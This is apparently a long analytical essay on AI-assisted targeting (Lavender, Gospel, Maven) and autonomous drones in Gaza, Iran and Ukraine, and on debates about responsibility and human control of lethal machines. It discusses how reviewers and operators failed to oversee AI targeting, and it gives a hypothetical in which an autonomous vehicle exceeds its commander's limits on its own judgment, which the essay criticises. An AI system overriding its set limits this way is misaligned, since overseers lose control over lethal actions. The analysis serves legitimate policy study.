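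Official summaries can narrow the list of causes further. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg accident to too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" and cohesion. It leaves out the faulty IFF and data link, which feature prominently in the investigation. Someone who read only the summary would conclude that the remedy was almost entirely training.

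More recent losses add little evidence so far. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences for shooting down three American fighters in March 2026, during the war with Iran. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports suggesting that a Kuwaiti fighter fired the missiles. If so, the case offers little evidence about supervised ground-based weapons. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that an American F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, notes that the military has not released its full findings and that the Pentagon is replacing the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Researchers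 who search future records for the old term may miss some cases.

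## What have recent wars shown about AI targeting and autonomous drones?

In Gaza and Iran, software helped to find targets and officers were responsible for approving them, so people had a chance to stop a wrong attack before anyone fired. In Ukraine, a few drones have attacked with no link to an operator, so nobody on the launching side could stop them once they were in the air. Journalists and investigators have established much about who could have intervened in these cases, but no army has published how often its software picks the wrong target or how often its officers notice these errors.

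### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military was using software called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported in *'Lavender'* that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people, with little human oversight and "a permissive policy for casualties". +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), which put the number of potential targets at 37,000. According to *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover), the reports relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials.

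Longreads (2024) reproduces passages reporting that, early in the war, the army did not require officers to find out why Lavender had chosen someone, or to examine the raw intelligence, before adopting its lists. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. Officers did this even though they knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

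Checking only that a target is male can catch a mistake only when Lavender has marked a woman. If it had marked the wrong man, the reviewer would still approve the target. Reviewers could therefore catch almost none of Lavender's mistakes even if they all did exactly what the army asked.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. An intelligence source quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reviewed "dozens" of targets a day at 20 seconds each. Sixty targets would take 20 minutes at that pace. At ten minutes per name, 50 reviewers could have checked all 37,000 names in about 15 eight-hour days. Ten minutes may be too little for a serious review of the intelligence, and the officers had other work, but the army could probably have done a much better check than the one these sources describe.

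The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, +972 reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", and that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. Such an alert gave someone another chance to stop the attack. By then, they urgently needed to know who else was in the house, and they could not learn that by checking the target's sex.

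The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the software's output was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Nover adds that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The military's statement is compatible with much of what the officers described, since an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made the decision. The disagreement is about how carefully officers checked the names, and the military has not released records that would settle it.

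A few officers' accounts aren't enough to establish the average review time, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that reviewers typically had only seconds. The Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments also tended to resist an algorithm's advice. The army's rules may explain the difference, because an officer whose superiors have already approved the machine's list has less reason to question each name on it than a participant in an experiment, who can follow their own doubts.

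### Maven and the war with Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target. A user can then select the target, compare the available weapons, order the strike and watch the result, all in the same system. Analysts are still responsible for confirming the software's labels.

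In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but gives no error rates to support this and relies partly on Palantir's documents. A staff one hundredth the size also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

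The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days, or about 340 a day. An error rate of just 1% would mean about 130 wrong attacks, but the true figure isn't public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war (Al-Monitor, 2026), and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that it is unclear exactly how much the military relied on such tools.

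On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab by mistake. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not reflect the change.

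In March, officials told the New York Times that the US strike on an Iranian primary school was probably caused by human error rather than new technology. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes, including outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of the American reporting, gives details. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

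If this account is right, the staff thought the software was doing a check that its maker says it was never meant to do. The Pentagon's interface rules for weapons don't seem to cover Maven. Showing on screen when someone had last confirmed the building's use might have prompted a closer look. An explanation based on the same outdated entry would probably have helped less.

AI's role in the strike is still unsettled. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Both may be right. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article fiercely critical of the administration, also lists staffing cuts and a weakened civilian-protection office as causes, and a better display could not have replaced the people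 who used to do that work.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could catch another error like the one at Minab if it had access to the analysts' separate records and compared them with the target list. But staff who assumed that Maven had checked the data may assume the same of the new software, so they need to know which records it can access.

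### The test near Bakhmut

In Ukraine, a person still chooses the target for most drones with AI. The operator picks a target on a video feed, and software keeps the drone aimed at it during the final approach, even if jamming cuts the link. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition.

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had run a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line near Bakhmut and attacked whatever they found. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, describing the test: "There is no connection to the drone at all." The drones sent back no video. Crews later flew ordinary piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

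The claim that the drones acted alone therefore rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and the deaths are inferred from what the crews saw later. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds the caveat "if true". Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. But the test he describes conflicts with Ukraine's current rules, which makes it less likely that he invented it.

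Nobody watched the attack, so it is not known whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or trying to surrender. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the drones would kill everything they detected. Bystanders would then be spared only if the people who launched the drones had chosen an area without any. Assuming that an area had no bystanders may have been reasonable on an emptied stretch of the front, but it would be reckless near an inhabited village.

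### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

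Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how Ukrainian investigators reached that conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also examined an onboard computer that held images of the terrain, and experts said its code showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

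The missing antennas and the radio silence are strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. An operator could also steer through a fibre-optic cable, which emits no radio signals, but investigators would presumably have found the cable. The evidence that the drone could choose its own target is less direct. It depends on how experts from Ukraine, a party to the war, interpreted the code. Times reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians.

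The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Russian operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station and let it select the final target there. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the drone was meant to destroy propane tanks but failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

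We can therefore learn little from the deaths about how well the software recognised targets, because the drone seems not to have reached the tanks. An operator with live video might have steered it past the building or away from the people. But the operators had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, where they could expect civilians. A console better suited to the operators might have helped them hit the tanks and start a fire that could have killed more people.

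Removing the radio link also meant that detectors could no longer warn people of the drones. Three days before the attack, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister announced that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia and warned that "a UAV detector no longer saves you" (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Ukrainian forces could not jam the drones but could still shoot them down. *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reported the first confirmed interception on 9 July.

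Russia may have used such weapons earlier. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a May 2025 incident in which seven drones of another type, the V2U, reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected the targets themselves. But an operator could have redirected them, because V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still contained modems. Only those recovered in October and November had none.

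### When could someone have stepped in?

The table compares the four cases for which sources describe the human role.

| Case | Who could have stopped the attack | What they had to go on | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, Gaza | The officer reviewing the name, and whoever approved the bombing | The software's choice and the person's sex; more if they examined the intelligence | About 20 seconds in some accounts, but the army could have allowed more |
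| Minab, Iran | Targeting staff and commanders | An outdated record; a correction existed in another system | Not public, but the correction was at least six years old |
| Bakhmut, Ukraine | The people who launched the drones | The search area, with no video | None after launch |
| Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine | The people who programmed the drone; Ukrainian air defence | The chosen site and the kinds of object the drone would attack | None after launch for the operators |

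In Gaza and Iran, militaries could have used operator-centred measures after the software proposed a target and before the strike. The Israeli army could have required officers to note which intelligence linked a man to Hamas, and Maven could have shown the age of each record. Staff could also have practised on target lists with planted mistakes, such as schools. These measures would not have required anyone to react within seconds, as an air-defence crew must.

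A well-designed console could help a launch team in Ukraine only while it prepares the mission. The console might show the latest images of the search area, the kinds of object the software tends to confuse, and how long the drone will keep searching. But a family may arrive at a petrol station in that area after the drone has taken off. These drones fly without a link to the operator, so a fallback triggered by losing the link wouldn't help. After launch, only limits that the drone can apply by itself, such as a boundary or a time limit, would still work.

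The launch team also learns little from the result. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without a link, people can't verify what the drones saw or targeted, even afterwards. That is slightly too strong, because investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered code and terrain images, but they were on the side being attacked. The launch team gets back neither the drone nor its pictures, so it has little chance to discover that the software mistakes, say, ambulances for army trucks. Without that feedback, it is hard for the team to build calibrated trust in the software.

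Decision-support systems probably affect far more people at present than autonomous weapons do. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) reported that software that generates targets was already in widespread use in November 2026, while autonomous weapons were not. In the same article, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy complained that the UN talks on autonomous weapons were too narrow to deal with this software.

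### Missing numbers

The best-known error rate from these wars, Lavender's 10%, is hard to interpret. It seems to describe how often the software marked the wrong person, but the public doesn't know how the army measured this or how many of the wrongly marked people it attacked. Airwars reports that the accuracy of Maven's image recognition can fall below 30% in deserts, where weather changes the landscape. Analysts may discard most of the bad labels, so this figure doesn't show how often strikes hit the wrong target. Neither figure shows what share of the software's mistakes people catch before an attack.

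A fair comparison would need similar attacks planned without AI. The US military may be unable to make that comparison even with its own records. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped to identify them. One strike, on a parked car, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

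When Airwars and The Independent asked about the strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the targeting technology. The US agency that analyses satellite images already attaches a standard notice to intelligence products made with AI, so the military could presumably copy that notice into its record of each strike.

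Even with complete records, the effects of the software and its interface would still have to be separated from those of the campaign's rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented proposals, suppose each attack kills two bystanders on average and each wrong attack also kills the person wrongly marked. The hurried operator allows 962 attacks, 80 of them wrong, which kill 2,004 people who were not legitimate targets. The careful operator allows 850 attacks, 40 of them wrong, which kill 1,740 such people. If commanders kept the hurried operator but changed the rules so that each attack killed only one bystander on average, the number would fall from 2,004 to 1,042.

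Abraham reports that the army in Gaza combined little human oversight with a permissive policy on casualties. The death toll alone therefore does not show how many deaths resulted from poor checking and how many from what commanders had permitted. A slower and better-informed review would probably have saved some of the people Lavender marked by mistake. It would have done less to protect the families of men the software had identified correctly, if the rules still allowed the army to bomb their homes.

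## Does good design for the operator answer the moral objections?

Good design for the operator partly answers some of the moral objections to autonomous weapons. It can help people catch a machine's mistakes and give operators enough control to make it fair to blame them for a wrong attack. It does little to answer the objection that a machine should never choose which people die, however accurate it is.

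*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sorts the objections into three groups. Machines may lack the judgement that the law of armed conflict demands. It may be unfair to blame anyone when a machine does something that would otherwise be a war crime, a problem known as the responsibility gap. And some critics, including the Holy See, think it wrong in itself to let a machine control a person's life or death. Better machines could in principle overcome the objection about judgement, but not the Holy See's objection, which doesn't depend on how well the machine performs.

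### Machines that misjudge people

Deveraux quotes two philosophers who doubt that machines can tell whom they may attack. Leonard Kahn argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and expects machines to have difficulty with people who are retreating, wounded or surrendering. Robert Sparrow argues that recognising combatants isn't enough, because whether a target is legitimate depends on context, which is often political.

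Deveraux replies that engineers could program a machine to recognise the typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and a position in enemy-held territory. But a badly wounded soldier may show all three signs, and the law protects soldiers who can no longer fight. He expects that machines will eventually learn to recognise surrender, and notes that Sparrow concedes the question of surrender seldom arises in some military roles.

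An operator watching a live video feed might see a soldier drop a rifle and raise both hands when the software has missed it. This works only if the video link holds and the operator has time to look. Better software might recognise the surrender without anyone watching, so answering the objection about surrender may not require a human operator.

### Sparrow's responsibility argument

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, sets mistakes aside. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has identified them correctly and has its own reasons for killing them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. His argument runs as follows:

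1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for the bombing if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine learned from experience and made a choice that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander can't fairly answer for it if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine can't answer for it, because blame makes sense only where punishment is possible, and a machine can't suffer in the way that punishment requires.
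5. Nobody can fairly answer for the bombing, so it is unethical to use such a weapon.

The opening premise is plausible. Sparrow argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemies, "we treat our enemy like vermin". Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and the laws of war can hardly restrain people if nobody can identify who broke them. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents. A weapon fails his test only if its nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

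The premise about commanders is more doubtful. Sparrow agrees that a commander who fires artillery must answer for shells that land off target, because the commander accepted that risk. He thinks this reasoning fails once a weapon chooses for itself, and he likens such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be responsible for them. Yet if an officer sent a child into battle, most people would blame the officer for what the child did there. Likewise, a commander is reckless to launch a weapon knowing that it may bomb surrendering soldiers. If thorough tests gave the commander good reason to think it never would, there may be nobody to blame if it does, but the same is true when a well-made shell goes astray.

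Sparrow could answer that the bombing was a decision, whereas the stray shell was an accident. That answer works only if the machine has something like reasons of its own, and he doesn't settle whether machines ever will. He exempts weapons that only steer themselves or pursue a target after launch, because he thinks they raise no new ethical questions. A drone that mistakes a timber lorry in a photograph for a missile launcher is a borderline case, because it selects its own target but doesn't defy anyone's wishes.

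For weapons like this drone, the responsibility gap is mostly a practical problem that arises because many people each contribute a little. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that commanders, supervisors, manufacturers, programmers and weapons reviewers could all plead that they had a limited role and couldn't predict what the weapon would do. Criminal courts need proof of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and may find none. Some kinds of civil liability require much less, so a victim's family might receive compensation even if nobody is convicted.

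### Can an informed operator fill the gap?

Sparrow accepts that requiring an operator's approval for every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up and enemies attack radio links. He also thinks some of the problem remains even with an operator. In his example, a fighter pilot has a display on which AI marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If a mark is wrong and the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible.

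Whether an operator is morally responsible depends largely on what they could have known and done. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the basic conditions for moral responsibility: a person must decide freely, have the necessary knowledge and ability, and be able to foresee the consequences. Devitt also quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks that anyone making a lethal decision needs training, good information and enough time to deliberate.

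Good design can provide some of what an operator needs to be fairly held responsible, such as information and time to act. Suppose the screen at an air-defence battery shows that a friendly jet is due on the same bearing as a suspected missile. If the operator sees this and has time to stop the launch but does nothing, the operator is fairly to blame. If nobody connected the flight schedule to the display, the operator is much less to blame, and investigators should ask who left it out. If the jet has strayed from its schedule with a broken transponder, there may be nobody to blame.

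If the machine is so much better than the operator at recognising targets that the operator hardly influences the result, as in Douer and Meyer's model, even a well-informed operator deserves less of the blame.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give the victims' families someone to confront and the signatory a strong reason to insist on good tests. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. If a thoroughly tested weapon did something nobody could have foreseen, the general who signed for it might owe the families an explanation, compensation and a resignation, but would not have committed murder.

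### The operator as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but they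 had relied on misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with clogged filters.

Elish sees the same danger in self-driving cars. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver at the wheel, who was there to monitor the system and take over in an emergency, afterwards faced possible criminal charges. The Patriot director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown was in a similar position.

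Giving a weapon an operator can create a scapegoat without closing the responsibility gap. A veto button is easy to add, and after a wrong attack, investigators can ask why the operator didn't press it.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) sensibly propose that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. An operator with three alerts to answer in twelve seconds may have the authority to stop each attack but not the ability, and a better console might help. When an operator has the ability but is under orders never to delay a launch, only a commander can help, by changing those orders.

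### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the kind of control that would make it fair to hold someone responsible. They start from a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of that process and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

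The first is tracking, which means that the whole system, including the weapon and its users, must respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, in which the mercury follows the temperature regardless of the humidity. If a commander wants to spare civilians, the attack should change when civilians appear.

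Good test results don't prove that a weapon meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs without error. It relied on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A drone that finds every missile launcher on a test range may likewise be responding to the trees the testers parked them under.

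The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show how this can fail even with well-meaning people, because no one person meets both requirements. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts the responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimates the weapon.

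The table applies the two conditions to a veto button at the air-defence battery and to a drone that flies without a radio link.

| | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Veto button | Works if the operator can notice a reason to stop and has time to act on it; fails if the screen hides the reason or another alert gets in the way | Works if the operator or commander knows how the software fails and accepts blame for letting an attack proceed; fails if each assumes that the other is checking |
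| Drone with a fixed area, target type and time limit | Works for reasons that people can turn into limits and facts that the drone can detect; fails if bystanders arrive and the drone can't recognise them | Works if the commander understands how the drone behaves within its limits and accepts blame for the result; fails if the commander has only the maker's assurances |

A veto button isn't automatically better than limits set before launch. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* similarly argues that involving a person does not guarantee effective control when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. People can also be responsible for something they could no longer control when it happened. Drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash, but they are to blame because they chose to drink and then drive. A commander who launches a drone without finding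 out what it tends to mistake for a target is to blame for much the same reason.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make an attack right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack is in control of it, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and it's clear who is to blame. Those who sent a self-targeting drone to a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia can be held responsible for that choice, whatever target the drone selected when it arrived. Knowing who is responsible may help a prosecutor, but it didn't protect the people at the petrol station.

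### Is control before launch enough?

Deveraux holds that people are always in control through design and tasking. He wants the Pentagon to redefine "the loop" as everything people consider in designing and using a weapon. No weapon could then be beyond human control, but only by definition, and the phrase "under human control" could no longer be used to distinguish a carefully planned attack from a careless one. His four pillars are more useful because a staff can fail to meet them.

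Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a stronger version of the argument, made by Roorda. He argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, will use an autonomous weapon only where it will do what they intend, and that they are to blame if they use it elsewhere. He concludes that there is no responsibility gap in either case.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control an attack from far away and well in advance, but they doubt that today's procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general can sign the order without being able to answer any of these questions. Human-centric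 design could help, but it would have to serve the commander rather than the operator, and most of the help would come from training and honest documentation.

In *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello (2021) goes further, arguing that "full" autonomy is unproblematic if we take military planning and responsible design together. That seems too optimistic, because planning and design both happen before anyone knows what the weapon will encounter.

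Other researchers would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base the idea on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The machine would receive a purpose and limits, then act on its own initiative. The researchers argue that human decisions precede every use of such a machine, so there is always a chain of responsibility. But if none of the people who made those decisions understood what the machine might do, the tracing condition fails.

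Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report with a recommendation if a detour would lengthen the journey by more than 5%. A fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the decision later. This is sensible in a rescue, but an armed drone that behaved the same way might attack outside its permitted area because it calculated that its commander would agree. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon in that position to stop or ask for instructions.

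The comparison with human subordinates also fails on accountability, where it matters most. A lieutenant who exceeds orders and kills civilians can stand trial, but a drone can't. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander and a machine can't have mutual trust, and they look for accountability in the military unit as a whole. A unit can investigate, apologise and retrain, but punishing all its members for one drone's attack would be unfair to most of them.

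Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous weapon. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first get to know the weapon through exercises and simulations, which would slow down fast engagements and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow them.

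A directive written in advance is a good answer to the complaint that twelve seconds is too short to think, because the commander would already have done most of the thinking. But unlike a patient, who writes a care directive about their own body, a commander would be writing about other people's. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for the plan to work.

A more basic objection to relying on control before launch is that a commander who approves a category of target has not judged the particular person or place. Deveraux suggests, for example, that autonomous weapons could find enemy command posts by searching for tents with heavy electromagnetic emissions. A commander might approve that description after careful thought, and the weapon might then find a field hospital with a busy radio, without anyone having judged that particular tent to be a lawful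 target.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make much the same objection to the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They think this may be adequate for targets whose location is known in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for targets after launch. A state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, and its soldiers would have no way to fulfil it once the weapon is launched.

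A defender might reply that artillery has the same problem. Deveraux cites a 2018 American working paper for the argument that using an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be like shelling the complex. That comparison is fair because someone has judged the place, but it doesn't apply to a drone that searches a whole valley for anything that matches a description.

Autonomy after launch can also protect people. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers a child who walks into a targeted building while a weapon is on its way. If an ordinary missile kills the child, people have usually regarded the death as terrible but not immoral, because the attackers did their best with what they knew. An autonomous weapon that could recognise the child and break off the attack would be better. So it matters whether a weapon uses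 its autonomy to find new targets or only to call off attacks that a person has already chosen.

### Does being killed by a machine wrong the victim?

The dignity argument applies even if the target is lawful and the weapon never misses. As Amoroso and Tamburrini explain it, citing Asaro and the human-rights lawyer Christof Heyns, the argument is that only people should make decisions about other people's lives. Someone facing a machine can't appeal to shared humanity, as they could with another person.

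A story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, gives the argument some support. In Devitt's retelling, a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers didn't shoot her, although Devitt describes her as a combatant whom an autonomous weapon might lawfully have targeted.

Engineers could program a weapon never to attack children, but they can't list in advance every case in which a decent person would hold fire. But soldiers also kill out of fear, anger or revenge, and those killings don't seem to respect the victim's dignity any more than killings by a machine do.

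Missiles and artillery pose the greatest difficulty for the argument that killing people without considering them as individuals violates their dignity. A shell can't respond to a white flag, and the crew who fired it may never see the people it kills. If the argument is right, much of modern warfare already violates people's dignity.

Defenders of the argument could accept this for at least some older weapons. Sparrow objects to anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Defenders could instead say that a gunner at least decides to fire at a particular place and time. Their objection would then be to weapons that nobody aims, and a drone restricted to one headquarters building might be acceptable. Sparrow's own *Robots and respect* (2016) begins with an ethical case for autonomous targeting in at least some circumstances.

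According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine can't act for the right reasons and that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code. The paper rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

The dispute matters most when the machine is safer than human crews. Suppose the crews would wrongly kill ten people in a campaign and an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill five. Anyone who believes a human must always make the decision to kill has to choose the crews, and would struggle to justify the five extra deaths to the victims' families. Someone who treats dignity as one important consideration among several could accept the weapon here, but still prefer the crews if the difference were small.

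The argument is also much weaker when the target is an object. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend it to decisions about property, but the rockets that Iron Dome shoots down have no dignity to violate.

### With a perfect interface

If a console showed all the system's data, the operator understood it at once, and a stop command always arrived in time, the operator would catch every mistake visible in the data. The objection that machines misjudge people would still apply when the data are wrong or incomplete, as when a friendly jet is on no schedule and sends no signal.

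Good design would mostly close the responsibility gap for attacks that an operator watches. Operators who saw a wrong attack coming and let it happen would deserve blame if their orders allowed them to stop it. If nobody could have known the attack was wrong, there might be no one to blame, as with any other weapon. But a drone that flies without a link to an operator has no console to improve, so whether anyone is responsible for its attacks depends on what its designers and commander understood before launch.

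The dignity objection would still apply wherever the machine selects the targets. A perfect interface would let a person consider each human target and decide whether to attack, which should satisfy most critics if the person did so. But it wouldn't make anyone consider the targets. The Israeli officers who reportedly checked only the sex of Lavender's targets were not required to check anything else.

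Even a perfect interface would not change what the operator's orders permit. If a commander accepts twenty civilian deaths to kill one fighter, the operator may see all twenty civilians clearly on the screen and still let the attack go ahead.

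## Would limits on targets, places and numbers prevent more harm?

Limits on what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and how often could prevent more wrongful harm than a better console, especially when the operator has little time or no link to the weapon. These limits work even if nobody is watching, but they also rule out some useful attacks and can fail when the software mistakes a civilian or friendly object for a permitted target.

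### How limits reduce exposure to error

Suppose a group of drones searches an area for enemy vehicles while civilian vehicles keep driving through it. The expected number of wrong attacks is

area × time × civilian traffic × error rate.

In an invented example, the drones search ten square kilometres for three hours. Two civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre per hour (the civilian traffic), and the software mistakes 1% of them for targets (the error rate). The drones come across 60 civilian vehicles per mission, so 100 missions lead to about 60 wrong attacks. Each row of the table adds one safeguard to the original mission.

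| Safeguard | Wrong attacks per 100 missions | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | None |
| An operator who catches 60% of mistakes | 24 | The drones need a working link, and the operator rejects some correct attacks |
| Half the area, for one hour | 10 | The drones miss enemy vehicles that are elsewhere or arrive later |
| Only tanks, for which the software mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles | 6 | Supply trucks and launchers on lorries escape |
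| Only places with one-fortieth of the civilian traffic | 1.5 | The enemy is safe from the drones in towns |

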